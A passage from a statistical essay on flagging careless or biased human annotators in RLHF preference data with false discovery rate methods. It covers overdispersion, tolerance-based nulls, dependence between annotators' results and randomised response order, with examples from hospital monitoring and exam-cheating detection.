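Two of the reading annotators, numbers 57 and 69, each clicked left six times out of six. The method flagged annotator 69 but not 57. Xu and colleagues found that annotator 57 had agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs, and annotator 69 on only three. They present the case as an argument against a simple cut-off on the ratio of left to right clicks.

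The model's position term has less to explain when an annotator's clicks agree with the scores. If the two texts in every pair differ by 0.5 in score, the score differences for annotator 57 add up to 2, because the left text scored higher five times and lower once. The annotator's six left clicks add up to 6, which leaves 4 for the position term to explain, or 0.67 per click. For annotator 69, the score differences cancel out, so the position term explains the full 1.0 per click.

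This adjustment is partly sensible, because a careful reader would click left often if the better text happened to be on the left five times out of six. But the scores come from the crowd, so an annotator whose favourites happened to appear on the left would look biased if their taste was unusual, but not if it was ordinary.

Disagreement also makes an annotator's results noisier. When the score difference is 0.5, a choice that agrees with the ranking leaves 0.5 unexplained, and a choice that disagrees leaves 1.5. The estimated position terms of annotators who often disagree therefore vary more by chance, but the model assumes equal noise for everyone. This problem couldn't appear in the simulation, because all the sound annotators in each setting had the same error rate.

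This is a serious drawback for preference data, since people can reasonably differ about which response is better. The position test avoids the problem because it is exact regardless of an annotator's taste. However, it ignores the quality of the responses, which could help distinguish a real position bias from chance. A company that uses the knockoff method on preferences should at least check whether the people it flags disagree with the majority unusually often.

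### Audiologists, police officers and exam takers

Researchers have also applied FDR control, or closely related methods, to other people whose work or answers produce data, but none of these studies concerns RLHF.

*Analytical method for detecting outlier evaluators* (2023) examines 68 audiologists who tested women's hearing in a large American health study. The researchers estimated how far each audiologist's readings were from the average, after adjusting for the women's age and self-reported hearing. They wanted the same chance of catching every audiologist whose readings were off by 5 decibels, so they used a looser significance threshold for those with less data. To estimate the FDR, they added up all the thresholds, which gives the expected number of false flags if every audiologist is sound, and divided by the number of people flagged. BH uses the same reasoning, and the paper recommends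 BH when there are few tests.

In a simulation with 100 audiologists, 8 of them outliers, the FDR depended heavily on the noise in the readings. With a 95% chance of catching a 5-decibel error, it was below 17% when the readings had a standard deviation of 8 decibels and above 80% when the standard deviation was 12. On the real data, the researchers showed results for an estimated FDR of 50%, which would be reckless for dismissing audiologists but may be acceptable when a flag leads only to an inspection of their equipment. Two audiologists stood out under every setting, and a third under every setting designed to catch 5-decibel errors. In *Hypothesis Testing for Detecting Outlier Evaluators*, Xu and Wang (2022) proposed an earlier method for the same problem, which tests the audiologists in steps, and assessed it by its true positive and true negative rates.

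Researchers used false discovery rates to flag individuals for bias before the work on ranking. Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, analysed 500,000 pedestrian stops that New York City police made in 2006. For each of nearly 3,000 officers, they compared the share of black and Hispanic people among those stopped with a statistical benchmark that adjusted for possible confounders, and they flagged 15 officers. Like the length test for annotators, this test isn't based on randomization, so the accuracy of its p-values depends on how well the adjustment works.

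Exams offer a case in which investigators had drawn up their own list. In *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019) tried to identify which of 1,624 candidates for a professional licence had seen leaked questions. Their model gives each candidate a probability of having cheated, and their rule flags the longest list on which the average probability of innocence stays below a target. They describe the rule as a Bayesian version of BH. It flagged 25 candidates at a target of 1%, 46 at 5% and 61 at 10%.

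The testing organisation, which had combined data analysis with an investigation, had flagged 41. At least 20 of the 61, or about a third, were therefore not on its list, although under the model only about a tenth should have been innocent. The organisation may have missed some cheats, or the model may have underestimated how many people were innocent. In simulations where the model was correct, the rule kept close to its targets. The researchers advise using the results as a first screening and then seeking other evidence.

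*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) applies BH itself to school exams in Colombia. The researchers tested every pair of students in a room in both directions, which makes 380 tests for a room of 20, and applied BH to the p-values. They looked for rooms where more than 60% of the students were under suspicion. The national testing institute makes students in such rooms retake the exam under closer supervision and doesn't use these tests to accuse individuals. The researchers warn that BH's independence assumption fails if poor supervision encourages several students in a room to copy.

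In the same study, the researchers checked their p-values by running the test on 100,000 pairs of students who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. At a threshold of one in a thousand, their preferred version of the test flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 pairs per thousand, depending on the exam. A company could similarly check any test whose p-values depend on a model by running it on data in which the fault can't exist.

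Work on careless survey respondents generally reports measures other than the false discovery rate. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) presents a method for finding the point in a questionnaire where someone stops paying attention. It reports the share of attentive people the method flags and the share of careless people it misses. Neither figure gives the share of flagged people who are attentive, because that also depends on how common carelessness is.

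The small trial in *Chatbot Arena*, whose data is the most similar of these cases to RLHF data, has the same limitation. The researchers picked 25 users by hand whose inputs were repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and added 25 normal users. At a significance level of 0.1, the test flagged 14 people, of whom 13 were anomalous, and missed the other 12 anomalous users. Only one flag in 14 was false partly because half of the sample was anomalous by design. If only 1% of a site's users were anomalous and the test had the same error rates, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would be normal. Neither this site nor *SciArena* corrects for testing many users.

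## What if every annotator differs a little from the rest?

The position test's null hypothesis is that an annotator ignores position entirely, which may be false for nearly everyone. Someone who chooses left 52% of the time in the long run has an average z-score of 0.8 after 400 comparisons. After 5,000 it is 2.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, though the annotator is no more biased. The z-score for a fixed lean grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so anyone with even a slight lean will eventually fail the test.

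### Why BH picks out the busiest people

Suppose 300 annotators have long-run rates of choosing left that form a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Half have made 400 comparisons each and half have made 5,000, and the rates are distributed the same way in both halves. By a normal approximation, BH at q = 0.10 flags about 69 of the 150 annotators with 5,000 comparisons and 13 of the 150 with 400. Its p-value threshold is about 0.027, so it flags someone who chose left in 51.6% of 5,000 comparisons but not someone who chose left in 55% of 400.

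Every annotator in this example has a nonzero lean, so every flag counts as a true discovery and the FDR is zero. The list of flagged annotators is nearly useless even though the guarantee holds.

Statisticians call this pattern overdispersion, meaning more variation between units than chance alone would produce. Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, show how it depends on the size of a unit:

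variance of z = 1 + n × (variance of the true rates ÷ variance of a single outcome)

A single choice between left and right has a variance of 0.25. The z-scores in the example therefore have a variance of 1.64 among people with 400 comparisons and 9 among people with 5,000, but the test assumes a variance of 1 for both groups.

Xia and colleagues used four years of data on deaths at 6,363 American dialysis facilities to test whether each facility had more deaths than its patients' characteristics predicted. They tested at the 5% level and did not correct for multiple testing. Testing against the exact null flagged 12.1% of all facilities, 10.9% of the smallest third and 14.0% of the largest third.

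### How hospital monitors handle the spread

Hospital monitoring is a good guide for annotator checks because regulators also compare many units of different sizes and have to guard against false accusations. They usually divide each hospital's deaths by the number expected given how ill its patients were. A funnel plot shows these ratios against hospital size, with limits that narrow as size increases. Hospitals outside the limits are possible outliers.

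The simplest correction for overdispersion multiplies the variance by a single factor, roughly the average squared z-score, which would be near 1 if chance explained all the variation. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, estimated a factor of 4.39 for deaths after heart surgery at 41 hospitals in England and Wales. This multiplies the standard deviation by √4.39, or about 2.1, and so divides every z-score by about 2.1. A hospital then needs an original z-score of about 4.1, instead of 1.96, to fall outside the 95% limits.

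Several hospitals lay outside the limits before the correction. Afterwards, one hospital had an "alert" for high mortality and one did better than expected. These two may also be ordinary, because about two of 41 hospitals would fall outside 95% limits by chance. Pavlou and colleagues did not apply FDR control to the 41 hospitals, but they recommend it for comparisons of several hundred surgeons.

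A single factor fits poorly when units differ greatly in size. For the 300 annotators in the example, the factor would be about 5.3, and the corrected 95% limits would still flag 13% of the busy annotators and almost none of the others.

A random-effects model avoids this by adding a fixed amount to the variance. It treats the units' true rates as draws from a bell curve and estimates the variance of that curve, written τ². For the position test, the z-score becomes:

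z = (share of left choices − 0.5) ÷ √(τ² + 0.25/n)

As n grows, the second term under the root shrinks towards zero but τ² remains, so an annotator with a small lean won't cross the threshold just by doing more work. However, the software's default test may not use this formula. Xia and colleagues note that the usual random-effects analysis pulls each unit's estimate towards the average and then tests whether the result is zero. For large units, this is almost the same as testing the exact null, and it flags too many of them.

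The choice of model also affects which outliers are flagged. On the heart-surgery data, the single factor flagged hospitals 2 and 6, one random-effects model flagged 6 and 16, and another flagged only 6.

True outliers inflate the estimate of τ², which makes them harder to detect. Solomon, Kasza and Moran (2014), in *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, tried to prevent this in a study of 523,462 patients in 144 units. They fitted a random-effects model to all the units and set aside 27 that looked unusual. They then refitted the model to the remaining 117 and used it to define usual performance for all 144. Fifteen units lay outside the 95% limits, nine with high mortality and six with low. Controlling the FDR at 5% left seven, all with high mortality. The drop from fifteen to seven comes from the correction for multiple testing, since both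 sets of limits already allowed for differences between units.

The limits may still have been too tight. The first screen set aside any unit in the outer 20% of the model's predicted range, which would remove about 29 of 144 units even if all of them were ordinary. Removing the outer 20% of a normal distribution lowers its variance by 56%, and the variance between units in this study fell by 55%. This drop is therefore not evidence that the 27 units were abnormal, and some of the seven may lie at the edge of the normal range.

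Three of the seven also had odd data. One recorded only 3.2% of its patients as on ventilators, against 32.4% in comparable units, which may reflect how it kept records. The other two had many patients with no severity score. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts should treat overdispersion as a sign that they have missed something, look for the missing factors first, and use statistical correction only as a last resort. For annotators' agreement with gold answers, the missing factor could be the language or difficulty of the prompts. A company could remove much of the spread by comparing annotators who do the same kind of task.

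### Estimating the spread from the middle of the data

Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) offers another way to keep outliers from distorting the estimate. He assumes that most of the z-scores near zero belong to sound units and fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram. The curve's mean and standard deviation define the "empirical null". The analyst subtracts the mean from each z-score, divides by the standard deviation, converts the results to p-values, and runs BH on them.

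One of his examples compares the pass rates of advantaged and disadvantaged students in mathematics tests at 3,748 Californian high schools. The centre of the histogram of z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.52, so a z-score about 3 away from the centre was only as surprising as 1.96 would normally be. Correcting for this can greatly change the number of discoveries. In a breast cancer dataset, BH at q = 0.10 made 107 discoveries with the standard null and none with the empirical one. In an HIV dataset, where the central peak was narrower than theory predicts, using the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

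Rice and Spiegelhalter (2008), in *Comment*, call the steps of this method "unattractively ad hoc" and worry that a less expert analyst could adjust the settings to get the result they wanted. They also note that it could flag one school but not another that did worse, which would be hard to explain to either. They prefer an explicit model in which the evidence against a unit always grows with its distance from the centre. On four of Efron's datasets, their model gave similar results to his.

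The theory is less secure than for ordinary BH. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) warns that using the wrong null can lead to many false discoveries, but adds that Efron's approach lacks theoretical justification even when the true null is normal. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) assumes only that errors are symmetric, not that they are normal.

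A few hundred annotators are also a small sample for estimating the standard deviation of the null. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 cases, the estimate had a standard error of about 0.03. With 300 cases it would be roughly 0.07. An annotator whose true p-value is 0.003 could then easily get an estimated p-value anywhere from 0.001 to 0.005, which is enough to move people on or off the list of flagged annotators.

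Units of different sizes are a further problem, because one curve can't describe them all. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, raised this objection about the schools, and Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, accepted that school size may undercut the comparison. Xia and colleagues later developed a version that gives every unit its own null. They group the units by size, estimate the centre and spread of the z-scores in each group, draw smooth curves through the estimates, and use the values at each unit's size to set its null.

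With this method, the 5% test flagged 6.6% of the small dialysis facilities, 5.1% of the medium ones and 5.8% of the large ones. In a simulation where 5% of units were extreme outliers, the method detected a poor unit almost as often as a test that used the true variances. An ordinary random-effects estimate did worse because the outliers inflated it. Xia and colleagues found groups of 50 to 300 units satisfactory, so a company with 300 annotators could form at most six groups.

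### Setting a tolerance in advance

A company can decide how much variation among annotators it will accept instead of estimating how much they vary. Morris suggests testing whether a unit's deviation exceeds a chosen size, k, rather than whether it is zero. He notes that this suits hospitals, since hardly any would have exactly the same underlying rate.

The same list can support different claims depending on the choice of k. In Morris's example, a fixed cut-off selects 63 of 3,000 genes. About 98% of the selected genes have a true effect above zero, and about 95% have one above 2.0, but only 60% have one above 2.8.

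His own calculation is Bayesian and requires an estimate of how the true effects are distributed. A company that uses BH can more simply widen the null hypothesis. If it tolerates a lean of up to three percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the annotator's long-run rate of choosing left lies between 47% and 53%. The p-value is then the probability that an annotator right at the limit would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Anyone closer to 50% is less likely to produce such a split, so the p-value remains valid and the BH guarantee applies under the same conditions as before.

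The table compares this null with the exact one and with a random-effects null whose standard deviation, τ, is two percentage points.

| Share of left choices | Comparisons | z, exact null | z, three-point tolerance | z, random-effects null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 5,000 | 2.8 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 55% | 400 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 400 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 56% | 5,000 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Neither alternative null flags the first annotator, but they rank the last two differently. Under the tolerance null, the evidence is stronger against the annotator at 56%, because 5,000 comparisons leave little doubt that the lean exceeds three points. The random-effects null ranks the annotator at 60% as more anomalous, since that rate is further from the other annotators' rates.

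A tolerance makes short histories less informative. Someone who chose left in 60% of 200 comparisons has a z-score of 2.8 under the exact null but only 2.0 with a three-point tolerance. The company also has to justify its choice of k. It could base k on how much a lean of that size harms the reward model, and it should fix k before seeing the results. Pavlou and colleagues similarly suggest that an auditor of hospitals could set the tolerable variation from historical data and publish it before the analysis.

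### When most people share the fault

Fitting the null to the data can hide a fault that most annotators share. In Efron's school example, the typical gap in pass rates between advantaged and disadvantaged students was 19.2 percentage points. The analysis subtracted this gap from every school's figure, so a school with the typical gap looked normal. The same could happen with annotators. If most of them chose left about 58% of the time, with a standard deviation of two points, an empirical null would centre on 58%. An unbiased annotator, who chose left 50% of the time, would be four standard deviations from that centre and would be flagged, given enough comparisons.

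There is evidence from Dutch intensive care that this problem arises in practice. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) examined 759,498 admissions to 88 units from 2013 to 2023. The Dutch registry judges each unit one year at a time. Only 12 of 877 yearly results fell outside its widest limits, which allow for overdispersion. Eight of those had low mortality and four had high mortality.

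The researchers then measured how much the remaining units differed, using the median odds ratio. This takes two similar patients in two randomly chosen units and divides the higher odds of death by the lower. A value of 1 would mean the unit makes no difference. The median odds ratio was 1.205 among results within the widest limits, nearly the same as the 1.212 for all results. Even within the narrowest limits (95%), it was 1.126 (confidence interval 1.104 to 1.155). Some units had high mortality year after year but were never outliers under the widest limits.

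Judging each period separately hides persistent faults of this kind. An annotator who chooses left in 55% of 225 comparisons every month has a monthly z-score of about 1.5, which looks harmless. Over a year the z-score is 5.2, and still 2.1 with a tolerance of three percentage points.

Termorshuizen and colleagues recommend keeping the funnel plots and reporting the median odds ratio and each unit's trend beside them. They don't call for tighter limits, because a high death rate, even over several years, doesn't prove poor care. The adjustment for patients' illness leaves out some relevant conditions, and a public label can damage a hospital's reputation and its staff's careers. A company could likewise publish the average lean and the spread along with its list of flagged annotators. If the average is 58%, the cause is probably the software or the instructions, as with the preselected left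 button in the picture comparisons.

### Carelessness and taste

A tolerance around a fixed standard suits checks for careless work. Efron described finding the right theoretical null as "the counsel of perfection", often out of reach for data like the schools', but randomisation supplies that null for the position test. The standard stays at 50% even if half the workforce clicks left out of habit, so the company only has to decide how large a lean it will accept.

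For differences of taste, such as how much weight people give to length, there is no correct value to use as the centre, so the spread among annotators is the best available guide to what is ordinary. A random-effects variance is more practical for a few hundred people, and the size-adjusted empirical null becomes more attractive with thousands. A flag from either method means that a person's preferences are unusual, which may be a reason to talk to them but is not evidence of bad work.

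Agreement with gold answers falls in between, because it depends on how hard the prompts are and how careful the annotator is. Xia and colleagues represent such mixtures with λ, the share of the variance between units that the units can't control. Setting λ to 0 gives the exact null, and setting it to 1 treats all the ordinary spread as outside the units' control. In their simulation, the exact null flagged more than 25% of large units and about 15% of small ones, while λ = 1 flagged about 5% of each. Intermediate values flagged somewhat more large units than small ones. The company can't estimate λ from the data, so it would have to choose a value by judgment, perhaps after checking how much closer agreement rates get when annotators work on the same prompts.

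## Why are annotators' test results not independent?

The proof that BH keeps the FDR within its target assumes that a sound annotator's result is independent of everyone else's, meaning that the other results would not help predict it. Annotators seldom work in conditions that guarantee this. They read the same guidelines and judge many of the same pairs, and their employer may score them against one another, so their results can be correlated. If the company repeated the data collection many times, sound annotators would then do unusually well together in some repetitions and unusually badly together in others.

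Correlations can also be negative, meaning one annotator tends to do well when another does badly. The best-known extension of BH's guarantee covers only a form of positive dependence. It excludes negatively correlated results, as Kluger and Owen (2021) point out in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*.

### The same hard questions

Suppose a company draws 400 gold questions from a large pool and gives the same 400 to every annotator. Half the pool is clear, and sound annotators agree with the gold answer 90% of the time. The other half is ambiguous, and they agree 50% of the time, so their average agreement is 70%. If the draw contains 215 ambiguous questions instead of 200, every sound annotator's expected agreement drops to 68.5%.

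If annotators answer independently once they have the question in front of them, the correlation between two people's agreement rates is:

correlation = variance of the agreement probability across questions ÷ (average agreement × average disagreement)

In the example, the correlation is 0.04 ÷ (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.19. The number of questions cancels out, so a longer check doesn't reduce the correlation, but giving annotators different questions does. If two annotators share only a tenth of their questions, the correlation falls to 0.019.

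The size of this effect depends on whether people find the same questions hard. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computing course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data. Two people judged each pair, and each rated the two responses separately from 1 to 5 and also chose between them. The researchers called a pair ambiguous if their scores differed by three points or more.

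Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give somewhat more than 0.1. With only two people per pair, some of the large differences were probably flukes, which would lower the overlap. But the format clearly mattered, because participants' choices matched the preference implied by their own separate ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people made the same choice (59%). A company that changes its annotation form may therefore shift many annotators' results at once.

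*Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label texts, suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from individuals reacting differently to particular items, rather than from the items or the annotators' characteristics alone. If preferences work the same way, a question that is hard for one annotator is less likely to be hard for others, so shared questions create less correlation between their test results.

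### Shared instructions and shared values

Suppose one team has learned to prefer concise answers. Its members will agree with the gold answers less often when a check contains many questions whose gold answer is the longer response, and more often when it contains few, so their results are positively correlated. A team that has learned to value thoroughness will do well on the checks where the first team does badly, so its members' results are negatively correlated with the first team's. Tastes that people bring from their profession or upbringing have the same effect.

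*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows how strongly instructions can shape a dataset. The paper examines 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowdworkers wrote questions after reading a few examples. On average, a benchmark's dominant word pattern appeared in 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In two of the datasets, the pattern was much rarer in questions collected without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused the repetition. But these workers were writing text, and someone who only chooses between two responses has less opportunity to imitate an example.

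Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They warn that annotators can agree because they all read an ambiguous instruction the same way. They use "error" only for cases where an annotator did not follow the instructions, and treat ambiguous instructions as a separate problem with a different remedy. A test of agreement with gold answers can't separate the two. But vague guidelines don't always produce correlation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, notes that unclear guidelines make labels less consistent, as one would expect if each annotator interprets them differently.

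Differences in values may cause more disagreement than carelessness does. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's data with the scores of eight reward models. Three reviewers then rejudged 160 of the pairs and explained their answers. Of the labels that all eight models contradicted and the reviewers also rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. When the reviewers disagreed with one another, only 2% of cases involved mistakes. Different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmless accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29%, and questions of personal taste for 28%.

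Annotators can learn criteria and thresholds in training or bring them from their profession, so colleagues are likely to share them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) attributes disagreement among its experts to different clinical philosophies rather than random error. Two experts from the same school of thought would probably disagree with the reference answer on the same questions.

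Shared working conditions could also make annotators' results dependent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators may move between labelling harmful content and ranking responses under the same vendors, incentives and monitoring. Strain from the first task could then affect many annotators' rankings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety work and content moderation, and little from preference ranking.

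Nobody appears to have published the correlation between the test results of annotators on the same RLHF team, and few public datasets would let anyone calculate it. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha notes that PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, does not identify its annotators.

### Copied answers and AI assistants

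Copying makes annotators' agreement rates positively correlated. Suppose two annotators are equally accurate, and one copies the other's answer on a share c of their questions. If their answers are otherwise independent, the correlation between their agreement rates is c. If instead both copy the same equally accurate AI assistant, each on a separately chosen share c of the questions, they both copy it on a share c² of them, so the correlation is c². The agreement rates of two annotators who each use the assistant on half the questions therefore have a correlation of 0.25.

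An experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, shows how readily people accept an assistant's suggestions. They recruited 410 annotators to assign themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to quotations from community conversations, with five people labelling each quotation. When the annotators worked without help, only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed were chosen by all five. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's proposals in advance, the share was 38%.

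The annotators failed about 12% of the comprehension questions, and this rate did not change significantly when they had the assistant's help, so such questions would not have revealed its influence. The annotators were assigning themes, and nobody knows whether people defer to an assistant as much when they choose between two responses.

Undisclosed use of AI is common enough to matter. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models, and 14 of those 44 had noticed very similar answers across workers. A company would find the practice harder to detect in preference data, because annotators who only click on one of two responses leave no writing style to recognise.

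Annotators who use different AI assistants may still make some of the same errors. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people about 70%. All three also chose the second response too often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in more than 60% of comparisons. An annotator who pastes both responses into such a model and selects the one it chooses could repeat its position bias.

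### Scoring annotators against their own group

Annotators' scores become negatively correlated when a company has no gold answers and compares each person's ratings with a consensus that includes them. Suppose three annotators rate how much better one response is than another, and each person's score is their rating minus the average of all three. The scores must add up to zero, so if one is positive, at least one other must be negative.

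If the three ratings of an item have independent errors with variance σ², the difference between each rating and the average of all three has variance 2σ²/3. Any two of these differences have covariance −σ²/3, so their correlation is −1/2. With k annotators per item, the correlation is −1/(k − 1). Comparing each rating with the average of the other two doesn't remove the correlation, because it only multiplies each difference by 1.5.

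Majority votes have a weaker effect of the same kind. When three people choose between two responses, at most one can be outvoted. If each errs independently 30% of the time, each is in the minority 21% of the time, and the correlation between two people's minority votes is −0.27.

The correlation between two annotators' overall results depends on how often they judge the same items. For ratings, if three people judge all their items together, the correlation between any two of them is −1/2. If the software instead forms a new random trio for every item, and 300 annotators judge 400 items each, any two annotators share fewer than three items on average, and the correlation is about −0.003.

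### A model with one common factor

A simple model can represent the positive correlations. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, use it to show how correlation affects a large set of z-scores:

z = own effect + √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e

A sound annotator's own effect is zero. W is the common factor, a single random number that affects every annotator, and e is a separate random number for each annotator. All these numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

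A sound annotator's z-score has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, just as it would without the common factor. The covariance between two sound annotators' z-scores is the average of their product. Every term in that product that contains an e averages to zero, which leaves ρ times the average of W². That average is 1, so the covariance is ρ. Since both variances are 1, the correlation is also ρ.

In the shared gold question example, ρ is 0.19 and W measures how easy the draw was. A draw with 215 ambiguous questions corresponds to W = −1.5. The sound annotators' z-scores then have a mean of −0.65 instead of 0, and a standard deviation of 0.9.

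Suppose the company flags anyone whose p-value for low agreement is below 0.006. Among 270 sound annotators, it would wrongly flag an average of 1.6 over many draws. With W = −1.5, it would wrongly flag about five on average, and with W = +1.5 almost none. About one draw in fifteen is at least as hard as W = −1.5. Kluger and Owen call this pattern bursty, meaning that false discoveries are usually rare but occasionally numerous.

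They use a more general version that allows several common factors, each of which can affect some tests more than others. The correlation that one factor produces between two annotators' results is the product of its effects on the two annotators. It is negative when the factor helps one and hurts the other, as with the concise and thorough teams. Separate factors for each team would produce correlations only within teams.

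Factors that push annotators in opposite directions can widen the spread of z-scores. If L is 0.436 for half the sound annotators and −0.436 for the other half, their z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 in a run with W = 2, compared with 0.9 in a run with W = 0. A company could mistake the wider spread for lasting differences between annotators, which the section on overdispersion covered.

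Correlation can also explain a narrow spread. According to *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007), it could easily account for the narrow central peak in the HIV data that Efron analysed. But correlation can widen the spread only to a limited extent. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof that correlation alone cannot explain a very wide histogram like the one in its lung disease data.

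### When the null hypothesis itself is wrong

In the common-factor model, each sound annotator's p-value is still valid on its own. The common factor W is as likely to help the annotator as to hurt them, so over many repetitions they still have at most a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Correlation only makes false flags more likely to occur together.

A shared influence that always pushes in the same direction is a different problem, because it makes the individual p-values wrong. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in genetics, where a hidden factor, such as the batch in which a lab processed its samples, can be associated with the disease under study. In their model, a simple analysis finds the true effect plus a bias from the hidden factor. They call this "fundamentally different" from correlation between valid tests.

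An influence causes correlation if its effect would vary when the company repeated the check, and a wrong null if its effect would persist. An unlucky draw of hard questions would probably be followed by an easier one, while a mistaken instruction would have the same effect until somebody corrected it. Testing the same people on fresh questions can therefore help to separate the two.

Suppose a team leader taught 60 of a company's 300 annotators to prefer the shorter of two correct responses, while the gold answers follow another rule. The team's rule reverses the expected answer on 15% of the questions. Team members agree with the gold answers 30% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest, or 64% on average. The other 240 annotators agree 70% of the time.

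Each annotator answers a separate random set of 400 gold questions, so the results are independent. The null hypothesis is that the annotator's long-run agreement is at least 70%, or 280 correct answers. Team members average 256, a z-score of −2.6. A normal approximation gives these averages.

| Rule | Questions per annotator | Flagged in the team of 60 | Flagged among the other 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
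| Each test at 0.05 | 400 | 49 | 12 |
| BH at q = 0.10 | 400 | 40 | 3.4 |
| Bonferroni at 0.10 | 400 | 14 | 0.1 |
| BH at q = 0.10 | 1,600 | 60 | 5 |

BH controls the false discovery rate here. The null hypothesis is false for all 60 members of the team, so the 40 flags count as true discoveries, and only about 8% of the whole list is false. But those 40 people were following their team leader's instructions, so a manager would be wrong to take any of their flags as evidence of careless work.

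No correction for dependence can solve this problem. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between the results, yet almost everyone it flags is from the instructed team. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the test then detects the whole team. Efron points out that every method of simultaneous testing fails if the null distribution is wrong.

The company can find the cause by sorting the flags by team. BH flags two-thirds of one team and between one and two percent of everyone else. The team's errors are also mostly on questions where its rule matters, whereas careless annotators would err on all kinds of questions. Sorting by team works only if the company records who trained whom, and a misunderstanding that spread informally would be harder to trace.

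Scoring people against a consensus can also make the null hypothesis wrong for accurate annotators. If one member of a fixed trio rates every pair one point too high, the trio's average rises by a third of a point. The other two then appear to rate everything a third of a point too low. With enough ratings, they will fail a test of whether their average difference from the trio's average is zero.

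A similar shift can occur when experts write the gold answers and crowdworkers do the annotation. Jha studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time. They named opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

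Some of these differences must be due to chance. The two experts disagreed on half of all the pairs, so their preferences were often uncertain. If everyone chose at random, two experts who agreed and two crowdworkers who agreed would still prefer opposite responses half the time. Jha's figures don't show how much of the gap comes from expertise, but they give a company reason to check whether its annotators as a group often disagree with experts before it tests individuals.

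### Independence by randomisation

For position bias, the company can prevent both failures by having the software randomize which response goes on the left, separately for each annotator and each pair. Two annotators who ignore position may choose the same response every time, but the side on which each sees it is still random and independent of what the other sees. Their counts of left choices are therefore independent, whatever training or values they share. A sound annotator's count is also independent of the biased annotators' counts, so the 1995 theorem applies.

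*Multiple conditional randomization tests for lagged and spillover treatment effects* (2021) gives general conditions under which several randomisation tests are jointly valid and nearly independent. The position test is an especially simple case because each annotator has their own set of random choices.

If the software instead randomises the order once per pair and shows everyone the same order, each p-value is still valid, but two people who choose the same response also choose the same side. If they judge the same pairs, the correlation between their numbers of left choices equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, which is 0.4 for two people who agree 70% of the time.

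If response order isn't randomised, a sound annotator can fail the test, as in the earlier example of the newer model. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, participants preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. People also rated the first responses slightly higher when judging them separately, so the researchers concluded that the first responses were better on average. Excluding ties, participants chose the first response about 54% of the time. Over 5,000 comparisons, that rate would give an annotator who ignored position a z-score of about 5.

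Descriptions of randomisation should therefore say whether each annotator gets a separate order. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, says that its developers randomly shuffled the order in which annotators saw the two responses. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), in which 100 annotators compared machine-written answers with real ones from online platforms, describes randomisation "at the item level". Either description could mean a separate order for each person or one order for everyone. The difference matters little when comparing two models, but it determines whether the annotators' position tests are independent.

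Annotators' results can still be correlated when each annotator sees the responses in a separate order. If one annotator tells another which side to click instead of which response is better, their numbers of left choices will match. There is also a small correlation if the company tolerates a slight lean toward one side, because the lean has more effect on ambiguous pairs. Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs, and each chooses left 56% of the time on the ambiguous half and 50% of the time on the clear half, for an average of 53%. The correlation is then about 0.004.

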